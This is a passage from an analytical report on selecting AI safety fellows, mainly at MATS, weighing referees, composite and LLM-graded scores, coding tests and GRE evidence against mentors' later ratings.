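Knowing whether a fellow had a referee at a safety organisation did not help explain mentors' ratings beyond the scores reviewers had given the application. MATS had these scores for 59 of the fellows, including one for motivation to work on AI safety. The scores account for 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and the figure stayed at 18.3% when MATS added whether the fellow had such a referee.

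There is little sign that insiders got in undeservedly, but the test could easily miss it. The mentors who rated the MATS fellows had also chosen them, and a mentor who favoured people from familiar organisations could have done so in both the choosing and the rating. A few outstanding insiders could also raise the insiders' average above the outsiders', even if the weakest insiders took places from better outsiders. And MATS looked only at where referees worked, so its figures can't show whether the references were worth reading.

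Having a referee from academic AI research was associated with lower ratings (7.18 compared with 7.67), a larger gap than for referees from safety organisations. In cohort 10.0, however, applicants with an academic referee were more likely to be ranked. Neither result deserves much confidence, because there were so many comparisons and so few fellows.

MATS recommends showing mentors more prominently whether an applicant has a referee at a safety organisation, because this is the easiest available sign that someone is already in the field. This seems unwise for a programme that hopes to find overlooked talent. Mentors would learn little that they couldn't learn from a good review of the application, and the 89% of applicants without such a referee would look worse.

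### Why an unknown referee counts for less

Economics offers better evidence on how much the referee's identity matters. In the working paper *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading doctoral programme and traced which applicants ended up at any top-ten programme. Each applicant had at least three referees, who wrote a letter and rated the applicant against their peers on a form. More than half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5%, so concern for their reputation evidently doesn't restrain referees very much.

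The references still carried more weight than the GRE, the standardised test for graduate admissions. According to the team's fitted model, an applicant with average references and average test scores had about a 13% chance of attending a top-ten programme. That chance would rise to 25% with test scores one standard deviation higher, or to 32% with references one standard deviation better.

Applicants with better references were also more likely to become assistant professors at top-ten departments five or six years later, even after the team allowed for the rank of their doctoral programme. Test scores no longer made a clear difference at that point. However, only 52 of the 2,456 applicants the team followed that far got such a job.

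Who wrote the letter mattered, as well as what it said. Bai and colleagues define a prolific referee as one who wrote for at least two applicants in the sample. An applicant with average scores and three prolific referees had about a 16% chance of attending a top-ten programme, compared with 4% for an applicant with the same scores but no prolific referees.

The team argues that committees have good reason to trust prolific referees more, because their ratings distinguish better between applicants. When an applicant had both a prolific referee and a less prolific one, the prolific one was harsher on average. Prolific referees' ratings also rose faster with applicants' test scores, by 2.2 percentile points for every 10, compared with 1.6 for referees who wrote only once.

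This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The correlation between ratings and test scores is only about 0.2 in both groups, so prolific referees spread their ratings out more without tracking the scores any more closely. Test scores are also an imperfect check, because letters are most useful for describing qualities that tests miss. Stronger evidence is that applicants with two or more prolific referees were more likely to get top-ten jobs than others with similar scores, though this difference is no longer statistically clear once the team accounts for applicants' doctoral programmes. Committees may also be responding partly to referees' fame, as reviewers did to the Nobel laureate's name. Of the referees who wrote five or more letters, 54% were in the top tenth of a ranking of research economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote one.

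Even if the committees are right, the paper's model shows why a good candidate with an unknown referee would still lose out. If ability and letter strength are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and γ is the correlation between them for a given kind of referee, then the best estimate of an applicant's ability from a letter of strength s is γ × s. In an invented example, γ is 0.7 for a referee the committee knows and 0.3 for one it doesn't. If two applicants both have letters of strength 2, the committee estimates the ability of the one with the known referee at 1.4 and the other at 0.6. If it admits people above 1, only the applicant with the known referee gets in.

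The committee reasons correctly, since people with letters this strong from unknown referees do have an average ability of 0.6. But about a third of them are above 1, and the committee rejects them all. To clear the bar, an applicant with an unknown referee would need a letter 3.3 standard deviations above average, which fewer than 1 in 2,000 letters would reach. When half the ratings are already in the top category or two, a referee may have no way to express that much enthusiasm.

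Other evidence helps this applicant more than it helps the one with the known referee. Suppose both take a test whose correlation with ability is 0.5 and whose errors have nothing to do with the letters. Writing T for the test and L for the letter, the best weight for the test is γ_T(1 − γ_L²) / (1 − γ_T²γ_L²), and the best weight for the letter is γ_L(1 − γ_T²) / (1 − γ_T²γ_L²). If both applicants score 2 on the test, the estimates become:

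| | Known referee | Unknown referee |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the letter alone | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight on the letter, with a test | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Weight on the test | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Estimate from both | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Bai and colleagues cite a case from Colombia, where the government introduced a national exam for students finishing university so that good students from less prestigious institutions could prove themselves. Attending an elite university then mattered less in the job market.

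### Referrals in other kinds of work

In much hiring through networks, an employee suggests someone they know and nobody writes a reference letter. Labour economists have studied whether people hired this way make better employees.

Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, used personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer, although their skills looked similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as other employees on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred workers in high technology produced more patents. Patents are the outcome closest to research, so the last result is mildly encouraging for alignment organisations that hire through people they know.

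A company's records show the performance only of people it hired. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) got around this by hiring workers themselves on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. They hired experienced workers and asked them to refer others, then hired the people those workers named and a random sample of other applicants. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiments, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, referred workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to submit their work and to do so on time, and 20 points more likely to continue in the job.

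The researchers then offered both groups work under another firm's name, without contacting the referrers. The referred workers did better there too, so the referrers evidently knew something useful that didn't appear on a résumé. The most informative referrals came from high-performing workers who knew the person they referred well.

Workers visited an airline's website or some Twitter feeds every day and answered questions about them. These simple tasks test diligence much more than talent. Researchers need diligence, but these experiments can't show that a colleague's recommendation identifies someone with good research ideas.

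To put referrers' reputations at stake, Pallais and Sands sent some of them daily updates on how their referrals were doing and hinted that a promotion depended on it. The referred workers did not perform measurably better. But these referrers had already chosen whom to recommend, and reputation probably matters most when they are choosing. Bai and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-ability workers recommended fewer relatives when their pay depended on how well their referrals performed.

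Rewarding referrals regardless of quality is less promising. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly introduced referral bonuses in a grocery chain and found that larger bonuses brought in more people, but of lower quality. An earlier version, *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2019), suggests that employees referred people partly for the money and partly to help friends. Referees in alignment don't usually get a bonus, but they may also want to help friends and former students who need jobs.

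### What networks miss

The case for relying on networks is that they are quick to use, informative and hard to fake. A phone call to a former supervisor takes a quarter of an hour and may reveal more about how someone works than a polished application. An applicant can use a language model to improve an essay, but can't easily invent a colleague at a known organisation who spent six months working with them. The economic evidence broadly supports this case. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists lower turnover, lower recruiting costs and perhaps higher productivity among the possible benefits, but warns that referrals may have drawbacks.

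Some features of a letter, such as its length, are easy to fake. In the economics applications, candidates with longer letters were more likely to be admitted, but Bai and colleagues found that referees did not write longer letters for the applicants they rated more highly. A committee that treats length as a sign of quality is therefore partly rewarding applicants whose referees tend to write long letters.

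The larger problem is that a network can recommend only the people in it, and it may overlook some of those. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) describes a recruitment experiment in Malawi in which men referred fewer women even when they were capable of referring good ones. Recommendation letters can also differ by gender. Bai and colleagues cite a study of 1,224 letters for geoscience postdoctoral fellowships, in which women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one. That difference could reflect the referees or the applicants. In their own data, Bai and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on admission after controlling for measured quality.

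In alignment, the people who can vouch for a newcomer are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who can work in the same office or go to the same events can get to know them much more easily. A programmer in Nairobi could run good experiments at home for two years and still have no one in the field who could describe their way of working. People who get a fellowship also leave with a mentor who can recommend them for their next position.

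Networks may also narrow the range of opinions in the field. People recommend those whose judgement they respect, and because alignment researchers disagree about what counts as progress, this will often mean people who agree with them. A newcomer who thinks a senior researcher's whole approach is mistaken is unlikely to get that researcher's strongest recommendation. Three letters from the same office are weaker evidence than three independent opinions, since the writers have probably discussed the applicant and share many assumptions.

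These drawbacks depend a good deal on when a programme uses references. If it uses them to cut 2,000 applicants to 200, people without connections lose their chance before anyone has looked properly at their work. If it waits until it has 200, it has time to call the referees it has never heard of, or to accept a certificate of skill in place of a reference. It can also ask those referees questions that don't depend on their reputation, such as who else they have supervised and how the applicant compares. Bai and colleagues found that applicants did better when their referees rated them above the other people those referees had written for. A physics professor who is unknown in alignment may once have taught somebody the programme knows well, and hearing that the applicant is better than that former student would be quite informative.

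## Written applications and the people who score them

A programme that calls referees only for its last 200 candidates must first narrow the field from 2,000. It usually does this by reading what applicants have written about themselves, or by having a language model read it. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* points out that some reviewers see only a short form and a CV, which reveal little about a person's motivation or ability to manage a project. The outcome also depends partly on luck, because an applicant may write about a project that the reviewer particularly likes or dislikes.

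### The MATS composite score

For cohort 10.0, MATS reduced each empirical application to a single number between 0 and 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is the multiplier described earlier, which is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. Suppose two applicants get 3 for everything. The one with direct experience scores 3.0, and the one with distant experience scores 2.4. The average among empirical applicants who reached Stage 3 was about 2.5, between these two scores.

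Better research skills don't make up the difference. With a perfect 4 for research skills and 3 for everything else, the applicant with distant experience would score 2.7, still less than the 2.78 of somebody with adjacent experience who got 3 for everything.

Direct experience probably does make for a more productive summer, but, as with publication records, it is weaker evidence of research potential.

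MATS chose the weights by judgement. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, the analysis works out which weights would best have predicted whom mentors ranked, using 480 Stage 3 applicants with complete marks:

| Component | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.18 | 0 |
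| Software engineering | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The fitted weights are quite different from MATS's own but raise the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71. That gain could easily be chance, as mentors had ranked just 65 of the 480. Weighting all five components equally does as well as MATS's own choice. The fitted weight of zero for machine-learning engineering is surprising in a field that trains so many models. It may mean that mentors don't care much about this mark, or that it overlaps too much with the others to add anything.

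MATS also tried other values for the relevance discount, but none improved the AUC by more than about 0.01, so it saw no reason to change the discount. However, this test only measures how well the discount matches mentors' preferences. If mentors underrate people from other fields, a formula that predicts mentors' choices well will also give those people scores that are too low.

### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

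As noted earlier, the score's AUC was 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 in Stage 3, and the first figure is inflated because low scorers rarely got that far. The figures in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* show how rarely. The last column here follows from the other two percentages:

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached Stage 3 | Ranked | Ranked, of those in Stage 3 |
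|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Even if mentors had drawn names at random from Stage 3, the AUC across the whole pool would have been nearly 0.7. The last column is a fairer test of the score because it covers only people whose applications mentors could see. Among them, those in the highest fifth were about five times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest, but mentors still did not rank 71% of the highest fifth.

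The commentary on these figures overstates how decisive the score was. It gives the top tenth of scorers a 60–70% chance of being ranked, but mentors ranked only 97 people in the entire top fifth, so the chance would be 58% even if all 97 were in the top tenth. It also describes the bottom three fifths as essentially never reaching Stage 3, but about a quarter of them did.

Those low scorers matter because programmes rarely learn anything about the people their methods would reject. Mentors ranked 22 of the 260, or 8%. Some had presumably come in by the special routes that MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes. MATS added 118 people to Stage 3 despite their low scores, and mentors ranked 11% of them. It admitted another 14 because of their coding test results, and mentors ranked five of those, compared with none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary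 way. A further 14 had failed Stage 2 but were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Eight of them were ranked, mostly through that process.

We can't work out from this how many good people MATS turned away, because somebody had a reason for letting most of these applicants through. But a mentor who had seen the trainees work wanted more than half of them, even though a language model had read their applications and marked them below the bar.

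A language model also advised the streams directly, recommending in Stage 1 whether each stream should advance or reject each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the people whom streams later ranked. That figure is less impressive because the model recommended advancing 91% of all applicants. Its strong recommendations were more useful. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants it strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it leaned towards and 0.7% of those it advised against. Mentors could see this advice, though, so it may have influenced some of the choices it seems to predict.

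The only outside check on the composite score is discouraging. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that set its own five-hour take-home test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the test result among the 87 people who finished, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which left little variation in their scores, so the correlation could be this low even if the composite is moderately useful.

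### Who does well afterwards

Mentors' choices show whom they wanted, but a programme ultimately cares about how its fellows perform. MATS says in its summary that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, although two of the three figures given earlier are higher.

The summary may nevertheless be closer to the truth than the figures. MATS used about five features in cohort 7.0 and nine in the other two, for only 55 to 67 fellows. With p features and n fellows, even random numbers would explain p / (n − 1) of the variation on average. A standard adjustment for this gives much lower figures:

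| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variation explained | Expected from random numbers | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The adjusted figures for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3. Correlations of this size are useful but leave most of the differences between fellows unexplained. Range restriction may make these figures too low.

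Human reviewers seem to have provided most of the useful information. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, they scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. MATS later used a language model to review the same fellows' materials and count the skills in which each was familiar, practised or expert. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the human scores explain 16% and 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The model's counts explain 5% and 6%, compared with the 4% and 5% that three random numbers would explain.

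The counts were only one part of the cohort 10.0 score, and MATS did not rerun the full grading on earlier cohorts, so the score may still have been useful. But MATS relied on a language model's grades to cut more than 1,000 applicants for that cohort, and there is still no evidence that those grades predict how well a fellow will do.

### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS analysed these four ratings using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that captures as much of their variation as possible. That scale captures 60% to 69% of the variation, depending on the cohort, which means the typical correlation between any two ratings is around 0.5 or 0.6. If the ratings were unrelated, the scale would capture little more than 25%.

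MATS attributes the correlation between a mentor's four ratings to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves the judgement of the others. Mentors may well think better of a fellow's commitment to safety when the fellow's experiments work. But people who are good at one part of research are often good at others, so some of the correlation could reflect the fellows' actual abilities. Either way, four ratings from one mentor are much weaker evidence than four separate measurements.

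Reviewers also grade the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that these grades correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. The grades are also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. Perhaps planning research, doing it and publishing it require different abilities, or perhaps the measures are very noisy. A selection method that predicts one of these measures could fail to predict the others.

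Mentors' ratings of fellows may not show whether selection has improved. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, average ratings stayed between about 7 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, with no clear rise when MATS partly centralised its reviews. Selection may not have improved, or mentors might expect more as fellows improve and give a typical fellow about 7 whatever the standard.

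### Rewards for familiarity

Some parts of an application are easier for people who already know the field. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the bottom fifth of scores and 15.1% of those in the top fifth.

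This could be reasonable. People who have read a lot about AI safety will know better which risks its researchers consider serious, and probably have better research ideas. MATS also wants fellows who care about the problems it was set up to address. It calls the question a cheap and effective screen and recommends keeping it.

A newcomer can lose marks for disagreeing as well as for not knowing. Researchers in the field dispute which risks matter most, yet an applicant who reaches an unusual conclusion after careful thought gets the same low score as one who guessed. Applicants can also score well just by learning the reference ordering, which people with friends in the programme are more likely to do.

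MATS suggests that most of the effect arises before Stage 3, but the AUC falls only from 0.65 in the full pool to 0.61 among empirical applicants in Stage 3. The question's added value over the composite score is less certain. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, including the question raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.71, which could be chance. No other signal clearly helps either, including a test of research taste. The number of AI safety courses and programmes that applicants had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

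Applicants who have applied before also do better. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. This may be because people who came close last time are more likely to try again, and because returning applicants have had months to improve. Having seen the form before may also help them write a better application without making them better researchers.

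In Stage 3, streams ranked 25.9% of returning empirical applicants and 14.6% of first-time ones, a gap far too large to be chance, though MATS describes streams as not seeing the two groups very differently. The groups' average composite scores were almost the same, at 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors were evidently responding to something the score didn't capture. Returning applicants may have had better project ideas, or some mentors may have remembered them. MATS can't separate these explanations because it didn't record which cohort people had applied to before or how far they had got.

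This is mildly good news for outsiders, since anybody can reapply. But reapplying takes time and some confidence, and the figures don't include people who gave up after one rejection.

### Applications written by language models

MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. The share of texts flagged ranged from 7% for one set of writing samples to about half for the answers on technical governance.

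Almost all applicants had to explain their ranking of AI risks. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose explanation Pangram flagged as machine-written and 9.7% of those whose explanation it classified as human-written. Mentors may have disliked the prose, or weaker applicants may have relied more on language models. The flagged applicants also had slightly lower composite scores, so there is no sign that the grading model favoured machine-written text.

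Pangram can be wrong, and MATS warns that the risk is greater for non-native English writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own work. MATS gives no error rate. If, for example, 1,400 of the applicants had written everything themselves and Pangram wrongly flagged 5% of them, 70 of the 772 flagged applicants would be false positives. If most of those 70 were writing in a second language, penalising flagged answers would particularly hurt people from outside the field's English-speaking centres. MATS thinks reviewers may already be penalising such text implicitly, and recommends telling applicants what the policy is.

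Catching applicants who used a language model would solve only part of the problem. A well-tailored application used to be informative partly because it took effort, which is the logic of Spence's signalling model. If a language model can write one in seconds, weak and strong applicants can both send one.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely the proposal fitted the job in about 1.6 million of 2.7 million applications for coding work between 2021 and 2024. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, and tailored proposals predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids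 ranged from $30 to $250.

By 2024 that value had fallen to about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took workers less time were more tailored.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are predictions from a model of the market before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed changes of that size. Freelancer.com proposals also differ from fellowship applications. Applicants on the site typically spent a minute or two on a proposal, whereas a fellowship application may contain original ideas that are worth reading no matter who polished the sentences.

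*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of the same website, suggests that assessors rely more on reputation when writing becomes less informative. It covers the months around the launch of the AI tool in April 2023. The tool helped the weakest writers most, which made proposals more alike. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation on the site rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this could favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in the overall number of people hired or jobs completed, though they followed the market for only five months after the launch.

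The same thing could easily happen in alignment. A reviewer who no longer trusts essays will pay more attention to publications, employers and referees, which outsiders lack.

### How much expert reviewers disagree

Experts often disagree about the quality of research even when they have a complete paper to judge rather than an application. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tested this twice, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

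In 2021 the committees made different decisions on 23% of 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Most of the agreement was on papers to reject. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 experiment, with 166 papers, had almost the same result.

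The committees disagreed most about the top papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Papers were chosen for special presentation partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is especially subjective. Still, fellowships are also highly selective. The special presentations were about 3% of the papers, and MATS made offers to 5.7% of those who completed an application. At that level of selectivity, different, equally competent assessors might well choose mostly different people.

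In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 experiment they had run. They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Seven years after the experiment, accepted papers' scores were unrelated to their citations, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the reviewers seem to have been able to recognise weak papers and unable to tell good ones from excellent ones. MATS suspects that the same is true of its applications.

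If a mentor's rating of a fellow is as subjective as a NeurIPS reviewer's score, about half of the variation in ratings can't be predicted from any application. The features explained 23% of the variation for cohort 8.0, which would then be nearly half of what is achievable. Mentors' ratings are probably more reliable than reviewers' scores, because mentors know their fellows for months, but the share that applications could explain must still be well below 100%.

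Cortes and Lawrence warn against solving the problem by making assessors agree, because two committees that both chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also point out that when mistakes are unavoidable, some variation can stop the same kind of paper from losing every time. In the 2021 experiment, when one committee rejected a paper, the other committee had a 15% chance of accepting it.

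MATS's central score removes some of that variation by applying the same standard to everybody, and it spares mentors from reading 2,000 applications. People who reached Stage 3 applied to at least eight streams on average, so if one mentor misjudged them, another could still take them. Applicants whom the score kept out got only one assessment, from a language model, so any discount for distant experience counted against them at every stream.

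## Standardised tests

A standardised test gives every candidate the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the answers by rules fixed in advance. Assessors don't need to have heard of the candidate's university or know their referee. A test also tends to help an unknown applicant more than a well-connected one, as in the earlier example of two equally strong letters. Once a programme has a test, giving it to the two-thousandth applicant costs little more than giving it to the first.

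Test conditions are never quite equal, because some applicants work in a second language, have a poor internet connection or have rarely taken a timed test. Still, these are smaller obstacles than getting a recommendation letter from somebody at a London research organisation.

A standardised test can be unrelated to research ability even if it treats everyone identically. The field's best data on this come from a coding test.

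### The coding test at MATS

MATS used the same timed programming test, from the company CodeSignal, in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether MATS accepted them and how mentors later rated those who became fellows.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Accepted | AUC for acceptance | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
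|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Test scores predicted admission fairly well but did not predict how well those admitted went on to do. MATS calls this a paradox, considers it one of its most robust findings, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

Reviewers probably saw the scores, so the test may have predicted acceptance partly because the scores influenced their decisions. MATS also counted an applicant's score as 0 if it had marked them as cheating. If reviewers rejected those applicants for cheating, the AUC overstates how well the test itself predicted acceptance.

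Cohort 10.0 took a different version of the test, written for MATS. Among empirical applicants in Stage 3, MATS found that the test predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.61, and that adding it to the composite score raised the composite's AUC by only 0.01. MATS also reports a correlation of 0.15 between the coding test and results on the take-home test that Anthropic and OpenAI set. This is slightly higher than the composite's correlation, but the plausible range is −0.08 to 0.36.

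### How selection can hide a useful test

Range restriction might explain the missing correlation with mentors' ratings. An invented example shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose each applicant has a test score T and some other evidence O, such as publications and references. The two are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Performance is (T + O)/2 plus noise with a variance of 1.5. The variance of performance is then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the correlation between T and performance among all applicants is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

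Now the programme admits the 10% of applicants with the highest T + O. The calculation for this group goes as follows:

1. The variance of T + O falls from 2 to about 0.34, because everybody admitted has a high total.
2. The variance of T − O stays at 2, because the difference played no part in the decision.
3. T is half the sum of those two quantities, so its variance is (0.34 + 2)/4, or about 0.58.
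4. The covariance of T with performance is 0.34/4 = 0.085, and the variance of performance is 0.085 + 1.5 = 1.585.
5. The correlation is therefore 0.085/√(0.58 × 1.585), or about 0.09.

The correlation is three quarters smaller among those admitted, although their test scores still vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.76. The main cause is that anyone admitted with a low test score needed another strength to make up for it. Test scores and these other strengths were unrelated among applicants, but their correlation among those admitted is −0.71. The best coders therefore perform hardly better than the others, who got in for something equally valuable.

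Fellows admitted on T + O perform, on average, 1.24 above the average applicant. Admitting on O alone would reduce that to 0.88, so a programme would be mistaken to drop the test because of the 0.09.

Pooling the three MATS cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Even the example's +0.09 is slightly above that interval, so range restriction of this kind doesn't quite explain the result. The coding test also evidently had less influence on admission at MATS than T has in the example, where T would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.87. The highest AUC at MATS was 0.78. Range restriction should therefore have lowered the coding test's correlation less than it does in the example.

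The next table therefore adds two versions in which the programme gives the test half as much weight as the other evidence. This brings the AUC for admission close to the MATS figures.

| | Equal weight, equally useful | Half weight, equally useful | Half weight, less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the test for admission | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of other evidence with performance, all applicants | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
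| Correlation of test with performance, all applicants | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of test with performance, those admitted | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

MATS's results are very hard to reconcile with the middle version but fit the last one. In that version the test is only just worth having, because it makes the fellows' advantage over the average applicant about 7% larger than the other evidence would alone. The MATS data are therefore fairly strong evidence that the coding test was not among the most useful parts of the application, but only weak evidence that it was useless.

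Mentors' separate ratings support the idea that some of the negative correlation comes from selection. The correlations were most negative for alignment with the programme's mission, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Being good at coding is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety. More likely, MATS accepted some strong coders despite weaker commitment and some committed people despite weaker coding. For domain skill, which is closer to what the test measures, the pooled correlation is about −0.03, with an interval of roughly −0.17 to +0.11. That interval includes the first version's 0.09 but still excludes 0.22.

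Analysts can correct for this problem if the programme recorded everything that influenced its decisions. In the example, an analysis that included both T and O would recover the test's full effect, even among those admitted. MATS included the coding score alongside other application features, and the score's contribution was still small or negative in every cohort. But these analyses covered few fellows and left out anything mentors learned from interviews and work tests. Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure of research ability, for the reasons given earlier, so a test could predict good research without predicting the ratings.

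### The dispute over the GRE

Universities have the same argument about the GRE. The exam has had subject tests, including one in physics, as well as its general verbal and quantitative tests.

Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, followed 3,962 students who started physics doctorates at 24 American programmes between 2000 and 2010, about one in eight of all such students. Undergraduate grades predicted who finished. Scores on the physics test had no statistically significant relationship with finishing, and scores on the quantitative test had a significant relationship in only two of the four groups of students they analysed. Among American students, those at the 90th percentile on the physics test were about 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th. For the quantitative test,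 the gap was 9 points for men and 12 for women.

Miller and colleagues concluded that departments were relying on scores that excluded people without identifying who would succeed. About a quarter of programmes advertised a minimum physics score of around 700. Women made up 20% of American test takers but only 11% of those above 700. Scores could also be misleading for students from small colleges, which often can't offer a full range of advanced courses. Many students sat the test before finishing quantum mechanics.

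The physicist Michael Weissman replied in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2020) that these conclusions rested on statistical errors. One error he cited concerns the quantitative and physics tests. Students who do well on one usually do well on the other, so an analysis that tries to separate their effects will estimate both imprecisely, even if the two together predict completion well.

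Weissman also objects that Miller and colleagues' analysis suffers from stratification bias. It adjusted for programme rank, which in effect compares students at similar programmes. A student with low scores at a top department usually got in because of some other strength, like the applicant with a low T and a high O. Miller and colleagues argued that range restriction was a minor concern because their sample covered the full range of scores among physics students. The worked example suggests that this isn't enough, because a correlation can nearly vanish while the scores remain fairly spread out.

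In *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions"* (2023), Weissman reports that a reanalysis by conventional methods found a much larger effect. Among American students with equal undergraduate grades, the odds of graduating were at least three times as high for those at the 90th percentile on both tests together as for those at the 10th. If 60% of students finish overall, a threefold difference in odds would mean that roughly 72% of the higher scorers and 46% of the lower scorers graduate, a gap of about 26 points. Adding up Miller and colleagues' separate figures for the two tests gives a gap of 16 to 19 points, so the two estimates are closer than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. On either estimate, many low scorers earn the doctorate and many high scorers don't.

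Other studies that found no effect have the same weakness. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* points out that several took place in highly selective programmes, where almost nobody had low scores. In one study of four large state universities, men who dropped out had averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative test and men who finished had averaged 723, so the study can't show how someone with 500 would have done.

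A programme at Vanderbilt University came closer to a fair test of the GRE when it admitted 32 biomedical science students without considering their scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. It chose them mainly on letters, personal statements and interviews. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) found no clear relationship between the scores and publications, fellowships or time to finish among the 28 who completed the doctorate.

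That result is encouraging for people who test badly, but Sealy and colleagues go too far in claiming to rule out even mild relationships. Students who scored 20 percentile points higher on the quantitative test published 15% more papers, with an interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. At the upper end of that interval, a student 60 points higher would publish about 2.7 times as many. A study of 28 people would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time.

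Larger reviews favour the tests. Kuncel and Hezlett (2007), in *Standardized Tests Predict Graduate Students' Success*, combined results from many fields and found that scores had a positive relationship with every measure of success they considered. How strong it was depended on the measure, according to the figures that NeoAcademic's *GRE* (2009) takes from their review:

| Outcome | Correlation with total GRE score | Students |
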